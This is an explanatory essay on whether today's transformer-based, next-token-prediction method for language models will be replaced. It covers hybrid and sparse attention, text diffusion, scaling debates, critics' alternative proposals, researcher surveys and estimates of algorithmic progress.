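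Attention and recurrence have complementary weaknesses, so many designers use both. The Allen Institute for AI's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that transformers are good at recalling a precise detail from much earlier, while recurrent layers are better at tracking something that changes, such as a chessboard during a game. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) compared ways of combining attention with Mamba and found that they balanced quality and efficiency well, especially on long texts.

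Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from the autumn of 2025, have three linear layers for every layer of full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses even less attention, in only about 8 percent of its layers. These were side projects or mid-sized models, but Alibaba then used the three-to-one pattern in Qwen 3.5, its main open release of February 2026. A hybrid has therefore come at least close to the frontier. By July 2026 the Korean company Upstage had adopted Moonshot's linear layer for a 250-billion-parameter model.

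The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, reportedly dropped its hybrid design. Its M1 model of June 2025 had seven linear layers for each ordinary one, but M2, four months later, used full attention throughout. The company's engineers said that their hybrids had looked fine on standard benchmarks, but that larger ones turned out to be weaker at multi-step reasoning. They also found the software for linear attention less mature. The software may improve, but the weaker reasoning fits a theoretical result that Dubach cites. Unless a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm can compute full attention in less than quadratic time. Any layer that takes less time than that has to compute something else, and designers can only find out by experiment whether the difference matters.

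Other developers keep attention but apply it to fewer tokens. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a small component that uses little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention layer processes only the highest-scoring ones. Zhipu adopted this mechanism for GLM-5 in February 2026. The subtitle of a May 2026 survey by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the new open designs, from Gemma 4 to DeepSeek V4, as ways of reducing the resources that long contexts require. Newcomers are selling models with the same goal, including Subquadratic, which is named after it and released its Savant model on 2 December (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

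### Text diffusion

Diffusion models drop a different part of the standard method, which is writing one token after another. A text diffusion model starts with a passage in which every token is masked, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats until nothing is masked. During training it is given real text with a random share of the tokens masked and learns to fill them in using the text on both sides. Because it can fill in many tokens in one pass, it can be very fast. Google showed an experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells a family of diffusion models called Mercury.

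No leading laboratory has announced a flagship model that works like this. Most text diffusion models also use transformer blocks, so a successful one would replace next-token prediction as the dominant method but keep the transformer. When Potts asked Rush how diffusion would count in the wager, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

### What the closed laboratories don't publish

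Outsiders mostly have only rumours about how the most advanced models work. Press reports around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggested that it used "recurrent depth", according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026). A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its internal results through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a 2025 Google paper in which a network of k layers, looped L times, came close to the performance of an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks.

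Whether Astra does this is unclear. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* treats recurrent depth as a fact, while Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, lists it under "architecture rumors". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, are at most about twice as deep as GPT-4. That could describe either an ordinary transformer with more layers or one with a modest amount of looping.

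Even if the rumour were true, it would barely weaken the continuity view, since a looped transformer uses transformer blocks and researchers at Google described the idea in 2018. But it shows how little outsiders can check. OpenAI clearly thinks there is more to discover about architecture, since in June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper and an early developer of mixture of experts, to lead its architecture research. 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) describes the hire as part of a search for the transformer's successor, but OpenAI might also have hired him to make the transformer cheaper.

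### Has "transformer" been stretched to cover its rivals?

A critic could fairly complain that the transformer keeps winning because people keep widening the word's meaning. Linear attention is a good example. A linear attention layer updates a fixed-size matrix with each token, which makes it a recurrent network even though it is called attention. A 2020 paper that helped popularise the technique was titled *Transformers are RNNs*. By that reasoning, three-quarters of the layers that pass information between tokens in Qwen 3.5 are closer to the kind of model Rush was betting on than to the 2017 transformer.

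Two prediction markets on Manifold define architectures in ways that could classify the same model differently. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts linear attention as attention, so Qwen 3.5 qualifies as a transformer. *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts text diffusion as a new architecture, but not mixture of experts. It also accepts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components", so Qwen 3.5 could count as new. If Qwen 3.5 had topped the benchmarks on the day the wager ended, Frankle and Rush could both have claimed to win.

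The complaint is correct about the word, and defenders of continuity do better to drop it and make a claim that could be proved false. For example, they could say that every frontier model with a published design still has attention layers that use stored records of the earlier text, and that it acquired most of its knowledge by predicting the next token. A leading model that had no attention layers or was trained by filling in masks would refute this. Attention-free models exist, and one of them, Eagle 7B, beat some transformers of its size on benchmarks in 2024, but no frontier developer has publicly adopted an attention-free design.

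Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives to "pure-attention" transformers and asked how long those transformers would stay dominant. Qwen 3.5 suggests that their dominance is already weakening. But developers still tend to change one part at a time. Alibaba replaced three-quarters of its attention layers and still pretrained on text and applied reinforcement learning afterwards, much as it had before.

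### Did pretraining stall?

The continuity view would also be hard to defend if pretraining had stopped producing gains, because all the progress would then be coming from the later stages. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had brought smaller gains than the companies had hoped. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said at a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power kept growing but the supply of data did not, since there is only one internet. The cool reception of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 seemed to confirm his view.

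The laboratories have since disagreed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its improvement to better pretraining and post-training, and said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. According to Dubach, Dario Amodei of Anthropic still saw no wall in March 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that OpenAI described Astra as the product of several years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra was also the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though OpenAI hasn't said how much of that computing went into pretraining.

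These companies are raising enormous sums for data centres, so they have an incentive to say that scaling works. "Better pretraining" can also mean cleaner data or a more efficient architecture, which would not contradict Sutskever's point about size.

Some of the dispute may come from confusing prediction error with usefulness. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, even a tenfold increase in computing lowers the error only slightly, so a model could follow the law exactly and still disappoint customers. Outsiders would need the error curves of the largest recent training runs to check whether the law still holds. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, but nothing comparable is public for the models in dispute.

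### An experiment with chess

Outsiders can't inspect how frontier models are trained, so researchers at the University of Illinois, Columbia and New York University reproduced the whole training process on a small scale, using chess. Their July 2026 study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, is the most direct attempt so far to measure how pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other.

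The team pretrained ordinary transformers, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move, written as four tokens, one each for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special circumstance such as check. They then learned from examples to "think" by writing out several possible continuations, entirely in chess moves, before choosing one. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 if it made any mistake.

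The team tested how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They stopped pretraining models of four sizes at different points and used the remaining computing for reinforcement learning, testing 36 combinations in all. Pretraining was the better use of a small budget because extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for a weaker starting model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew.

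The results also followed a fairly simple formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, C is the computing used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. L is the model's prediction error after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. In the first term, models with lower error after pretraining end up solving more puzzles, and this relation was very close, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which was larger for models pretrained on more data.

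When the team used the formula to calculate the best split of the budget, reinforcement learning's share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. People who see a change of method would predict that rise. But pretraining still took most of the budget, and it set both the level a model reached and the speed at which it improved, as we would expect of a foundation.

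These percentages are not a reliable guide to a frontier company's ideal budget. The calculation stops at 10²¹ operations, while the next large pretraining runs may use a million times more. Chess also has a small vocabulary and an unambiguous right answer for each puzzle. The team repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text, using checkpoints that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. With this model, longer pretraining again predicted a higher score and faster improvement, but the team did not test how best to divide a budget.

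The team also examined how reinforcement learning had changed the models. It would have a better claim to be a separate method if it helped a model find new moves. If it only makes a model choose more reliably among moves it was already likely to make, it is a finishing stage. One way to tell is to give a model 16 attempts at each puzzle and count the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. By that measure, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt slightly, and more pretraining was often a better use of resources. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to choose.

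On hard puzzles the results were mixed. Reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, which is more than refining what the model already did well. It also made the model more confident in some of its wrong moves.

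## The case that today's method will be replaced

In the chess experiment, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already considered. If the same is true of language models, their abilities depend heavily on what people have written down. Several well-known researchers think this dependence will keep language models short of human-level intelligence, whatever developers add to them. They disagree about what is missing, and some have started companies to build it.

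### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the most radical version of this case. His test for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is whether a system can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this, but Byrnes doesn't think language models ever will, because he believes they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view, developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

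Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and plan. The genome is too small to contain what an adult knows, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers, and the simulations built on them are toy models.

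The cortex proves that a physical system can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, and even a small fraction of that would be much longer than the code needed to train a transformer.

Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need little computing power. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a system from scratch to human level, though he thinks researchers would more likely use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take 23 days to do that at full speed, so his figures are roughly consistent. They rest on his opinions about what the brain computes, which few people can check.

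Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. His reason is that a brain-like system wouldn't learn by imitation. Language models became useful early because they copy human text, but Byrnes thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. He compares the brain's method to AlphaZero, which started from random play. Most of the effort goes into getting such a program to the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that takes little more. Similarly, deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, which a transformer that had never seen any language would not do.

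A commenter on the essay disputes this step. They expect a weak, inefficient version of any new method to come first, and they expect people to run it on large clusters and combine it with language models long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. They note that the basic idea of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but today's models still took years of work. Even in chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that an AlphaZero-style program needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one.

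Byrnes answers this kind of argument by saying that slow progress needs a bottleneck, and that he can't think of one that would hold up a system after it had become impressive but before it was superintelligent. The commenter suggests efficiency, since the first working version may need a thousand times more computing than a brain. That seems at least as likely as Byrnes's picture, given how most algorithms have developed. Such a bottleneck would affect how suddenly a replacement arrives more than whether one arrives.

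### Four objections

Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, but he gives examples, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Solutions that seem simple in hindsight can also take decades to find, as Judea Pearl's framework for cause and effect did. However, hardly anyone was searching for a better suitcase, while thousands of well-paid people are searching for better learning algorithms. Byrnes relies more on the cortex, which shows that at least one important algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of work and billions of dollars, though this also shows how hard that algorithm is to find.

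Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival gets started. Byrnes denies that they will reach it at all, but he doesn't argue the point in the 2025 essay. He gives part of the argument in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Suppose a randomly initialised network has a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing some task, pretraining raises it to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 percent. Pretraining has then doubled the chance about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. Byrnes agrees that the last ten doublings turn a useless model into a useful one, but he concludes that the model's knowledge and its repertoire of reasoning steps come almost entirely from people.

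Readers pointed out that doublings don't measure importance. A model that memorises which pastry a Norwegian bakery is known for has gained information without getting better at reasoning, while a small improvement in judgement can matter everywhere. Byrnes's own example shows how much a small change can do. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it will practically never succeed. If it gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Byrnes doesn't count this as a new way of solving the problem, since the model could already produce each step, but a user who wants the problem solved may not care about that distinction.

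The third objection is that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes replies that kinds of machine learning can differ greatly. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, transformers and an older recurrent design have different curves, so we may be unable to infer anything about a brain-like algorithm from today's curves. That is true, but it doesn't make a thousandfold saving likely.

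Finally, language models might discover the new method themselves, which would make the change part of a continuous process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects them to help only the way search engines and programming libraries do. He adds that he wouldn't much mind being wrong, because he is concerned with the world after the change, however it comes about.

### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to keep neural networks but stop training them mainly on words. He compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, so the child has received around 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read. LeCun infers that most of what we know about the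 physical world is never written down.

LeCun thinks today's method lacks a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste most of the network's capacity on details such as the movement of leaves. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first summarises each scene as a list of numbers, s. A predictor P then estimates the next summary from the current summary sₜ and an action a. Training reduces the distance between this estimate, P(sₜ, a), and the real next summary, sₜ₊₁. The network could minimise that distance by giving every scene the same summary, so designers have to add something to prevent this. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the summary of the goal.

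At Meta, LeCun's group trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In June 2025 the group reported that the model could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not been trained in. According to the embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a system can't learn how to act by passively watching video. The V-JEPA 2 results are consistent with that, because the model also relied on robot data, but they suggest that a small amount of such data may be enough after training on a lot of video.

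LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company has not yet shown anything that competes with language models at intellectual work. V-JEPA 2 is also made of transformer blocks, so LeCun's proposal mainly changes how models are trained and how they use computing at run time.

One of his older arguments is weaker now because it depends on models being unable to recover from mistakes, and reasoning models can. If every token has a probability e of taking an answer off course and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is below 1 percent when e is 1 percent and n is 500. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero began checking and revising its steps during training, and agents now work for hours.

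### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks lack a reliable way to apply abstract rules. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti". The babies then reacted differently to new syllables that followed the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that didn't, such as "wo fe wo". They seemed to have learned the rule "X Y Y", where X and Y can be any sounds. Marcus argues that a neural network approximates such rules from examples, so it can fail on cases that differ from its training data.

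Symbolic AI, the rule-based tradition that declined in Hao's word counts, applies rules exactly but has trouble learning them or handling messy input. Marcus wants to combine it with neural networks. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, most AAAI members who answered a question on the subject thought human-level AI would need a lot of symbolic AI. DeepMind's AlphaProof combines the two approaches. A neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and a conventional program called Lean checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow.

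Marcus once ran a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber, but he now contributes mostly as a writer and critic. In a July 2025 essay, he claimed that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code. He has a point, since a Python interpreter is a symbolic system. But if this is the combination he wanted, developers achieved it by attaching a tool to a language model, without having to replace anything.

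### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees with people who believe in scaling, though they often quote him. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use growing computing power win in the long run over methods that build in human knowledge. According to youngju.dev (2026), a technology blog, readers tend to forget that Sutton named two general methods, learning and search. On the blog's interpretation, language models have scaled up learning, but from a finite supply of human text, and they remain weak at the kind of search that creates new data by interacting with the world. They may therefore be the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge.

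In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn what a person would say, whereas a mind has to learn what will happen. That April, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had proposed an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The paper describes agents whose experience is one long stream instead of a series of short conversations, and that learn from rewards measured in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or an exam result. It gives AlphaProof as an early example, which started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so it supports learning from experience but doesn't show that such learning can work without human text.

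An agent that learns from one long stream can't wait until the end to find out how it did. Sutton's solution, temporal-difference learning, dates from the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it makes a correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program rates its chance of winning at 0.6, then at 0.3 after each side moves once. Nobody has won yet, so r is 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the program lowers its rating of the earlier position to 0.57, so it learns before the game ends.

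In reinforcement learning for language models, the reward usually comes only after the result. *RL in Name Only*, a 2025 paper, argues that the usual setup hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. The model's "situation" is just the text so far, and each action adds one token to it, so the next situation is perfectly predictable. This criticism fits training on maths problems better than training agents, which use websites and programs that respond in unexpected ways.

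Sutton has sketched a design called OaK, in which an agent continually learns its own concepts, skills and model of the world. He says nobody can build it yet, because it needs networks that can keep learning reliably. Silver has left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a learner that relies on experience instead of human data. His company and LeCun's each raised about a billion dollars in the first half of 2026, so a lack of money is not holding these alternatives back.

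### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever is less specific about what should come next. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He said the main thing missing is generalisation, since models learn much less from each example than people do, and their high test scores don't carry over reliably to ordinary work. He described a coding model that fixes a bug, introduces a second one, and brings back the first when the user complains.

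Sutskever compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that people learn efficiently partly because they have a good internal sense, involving emotions, of whether things are going well. This sense resembles Sutton's V(s). His position is hard to assess because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has disclosed very little about its method. But his claim that models generalise poorly can be checked against their performance in real jobs.

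### Is continual learning a foundation or an addition?

Byrnes, Sutton and Sutskever all want systems that keep learning after deployment. Genewein and colleagues want this too, but they count it as an evolution of today's method. The two sides disagree about whether developers can add this ability to a language model.

Byrnes explained his doubts in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, around February 2026. In his thought experiment, millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity was once in that position and developed language, science and a global economy, but Byrnes doesn't think the models would. They might come up with a new mathematical concept if they were already on the verge of it, but they couldn't absorb it, work with it for months and build further concepts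 on top, because everything new would have to fit in the context window while the weights stayed the same. He also sees this ability to keep learning in everyday work, for example in someone who packs groceries for long enough to develop a feel for it.

As a simple fix, Shapira suggested letting the model take notes and starting another training run every few days. Byrnes replied that somebody has to decide what the new training should reinforce. A field the models have just invented has no human text to imitate, so they would have to keep whichever ideas lead to good results. That would be learning from consequences, as in Sutton's proposal, and Byrnes doubts it can work with language models.

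There are also technical obstacles. When a network trains on something new, it changes weights that earlier skills depend on, and those skills can deteriorate quickly. A 2017 method from DeepMind, elastic weight consolidation, limits the damage by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The protection keeps important weights close to their old values while letting the others change. This works for a modest number of tasks, but a network that protects everything it has learned eventually has little capacity left to learn more.

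Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported a second problem in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Standard networks got about 89 percent right on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler linear model. The networks had gradually lost the ability to learn. The group largely prevented this by resetting a small number of little-used units at each step.

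That remedy supports the view that continual learning is an addition to today's method, because it changes only a few lines of the standard training algorithm. It doesn't settle the question, since classifying images is very different from developing a new branch of science, and the experiment didn't show where an agent would get its learning signal. A fair test would start with a pretrained language model, let it update its weights from its own experience, and check whether it keeps improving for months in a field without human examples. Genewein and colleagues are right if it does, whereas Sutton and Silver are right if only systems trained from scratch on experience can do this.

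### What AI researchers expect

The figure sceptics quote most often is from the AAAI report, in which 76 percent of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, drawing also on feedback from the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked in universities and 19 percent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About 53 percent were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

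The 76 percent may not refer to all 475 respondents. They chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent, or about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI. AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent is a share of roughly 150 people, many of them with a particular interest in the subject.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem, because someone who expects AGI from a language model with continual learning could reasonably answer that scaling alone is unlikely to work, and so could someone who expects language models to disappear. The Decoder lists what the panel found missing in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers in early 2025 thought something was missing, but not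 that most of them expected a replacement.

Researchers had such doubts long before chatbots. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collected published arguments of this kind and defined current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas".

### Results the sceptics didn't expect

Since the survey, language models have done much better on difficult tests than most sceptics expected. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in March 2025, the best reasoning models solved only a few percent, although at least two people had solved every puzzle in the foundation's trials. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50 percent. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September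 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Byrnes has changed his wording in response. He told Shapira that he used to say language models would plateau, but that this was never the right term, since chess engines haven't plateaued either and can still only play chess. He now claims that language models will never match a human brain in some abilities. He also admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what they can do today.

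Byrnes has explanations for AI's successes in olympiad problems and coding. Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, but people have published tens of thousands of them with solutions, and a limited set of techniques covers most of them. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments, often for coding, so he warns against generalising from the progress in coding to everything else.

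The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because some of them were new. In the comments on his 2026 essay, Byrnes discusses the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He argues that mathematicians could understand the AI's solution quickly because it used ideas they already had. He contrasts this with the two centuries of work that led from early number theory to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that takes a student years to understand. AlphaZero built up that much new knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, and Byrnes says nothing comparable has happened with language models.

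That reply is reasonable, but it sets a much higher standard. Hardly any human mathematician has produced something that takes others years to absorb. Shapira made a similar complaint about the word "novel". All of mathematics combines a few rules of inference in different ways, so almost any proof resembles earlier ones, and a critic can always say afterwards that the answer wasn't really new.

Progress on FrontierMath has weakened the other sceptics' arguments less. LeCun's main argument is about the physical world, which FrontierMath doesn't test. Marcus can point out that the best systems run code and that programs check many of their proofs. Sutton can say that much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, although it always started from a model trained on human text. Sutskever compared models to a student with 10,000 hours of practice to explain why they combine brilliant test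 results with uneven work, so higher scores alone can't refute him.

The weakness of this position is that it is hard to test. The results count strongly against the view that language models would get stuck on hard problems with clear answers, but much less against the claim that they can't accumulate knowledge of their own over months or years, because no standard benchmark lasts that long. Byrnes concedes that he finds it hard to turn his view into predictions about what future models will and won't do. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but that prediction won't help anyone test his theory this decade.

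He did offer Shapira one example on a more practical scale. If he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language, unlike any existing one, and kept it off the internet, he guesses that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse at using it than he was. His guess assumes that Claude Code could read the manual and practise for as long as he had.

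## How much progress came from new methods and how much from more computing

The likelihood and importance of another change of method depend partly on what has driven progress so far. Over the past decade, developers found better methods and used far more computing. Their effects are hard to separate because many good ideas reached their full value only with more computing.

Researchers compare the effects of new methods and more computing using the compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the old method needs three times as much computing as the new one to perform equally well. Many estimates assume that this number is the same for small and large models, but it differs with model size for the most important change in language models.

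### Why the gain can grow with scale

Suppose the old method's prediction error falls with computing C as E + aC^(−α), and the new method's as E + bC^(−β). E is the error that no method can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponents α and β determine how fast the rest of the error shrinks. To reach a target error L, the two methods need

C_old = (a / (L − E))^(1/α) and C_new = (b / (L − E))^(1/β)

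The compute-equivalent gain is the first divided by the second:

C_old / C_new = [a^(1/α) / b^(1/β)] × [1 / (L − E)]^(1/α − 1/β)

If α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain rises as the target L gets closer to E.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted such curves to a transformer and to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was the standard for language before 2017. With E at 1.9, the fits gave a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the transformer. For a target error of 5.3, the formulas give about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ operations for the LSTM and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for the transformer, a gain of about 7 times. For a target of 4.4, they give about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ and 3.4 × 10¹⁶, a gain of about 25 times. Although neither method changes, the gain grows by a factor of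 about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's computing.

### Taking the transformer apart

In 2024, Anson Ho and others analysed hundreds of published language models and concluded that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate has been widely cited, and Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, set out to identify the inventions responsible for the gain.

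The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much extra computing the model then needs. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each block reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula for the units' output reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5 percent difference.

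The improvements also overlapped. When the team reverted four of them at once, to get something close to the 2017 transformer, the separate results implied a 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, while the direct comparison gave 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. These results are a good reason to distrust any total calculated by multiplying gains from separate papers, especially since the team found that the inventors of a technique usually report larger gains than people who test it later.

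They then included other papers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9, these make about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The scaling experiments explained most of that. The team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast their errors fell. The exponent describing this rate was 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the smaller improvements since 2017 had barely changed it. The LSTM's exponent was clearly lower. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at the easier error threshold and 29-fold at a harder one, and the team extrapolated it to about 77-fold at the amount of computing used in 2017.

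At the frontier of 2023, which the team puts at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better division of computing between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. (The paper's abstract gives 6,930, apparently left over from an earlier version.) Because these gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them by counting doublings. The explained gain contains 11.7 of the 14.4 doublings in the 22,000-fold total, or 81 percent, though by simple division it is only 15 percent. The switch to transformers supplies 72 percent of the doublings the team can explain.

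The total is much less certain than the ranking. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves held fixed at a point within the experiments, changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25 percent, which is less than 0.007, could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

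### A few large changes or many small ones?

Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, that efficiency gains come largely from "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite a 2023 survey for this and don't break down the total gain themselves.

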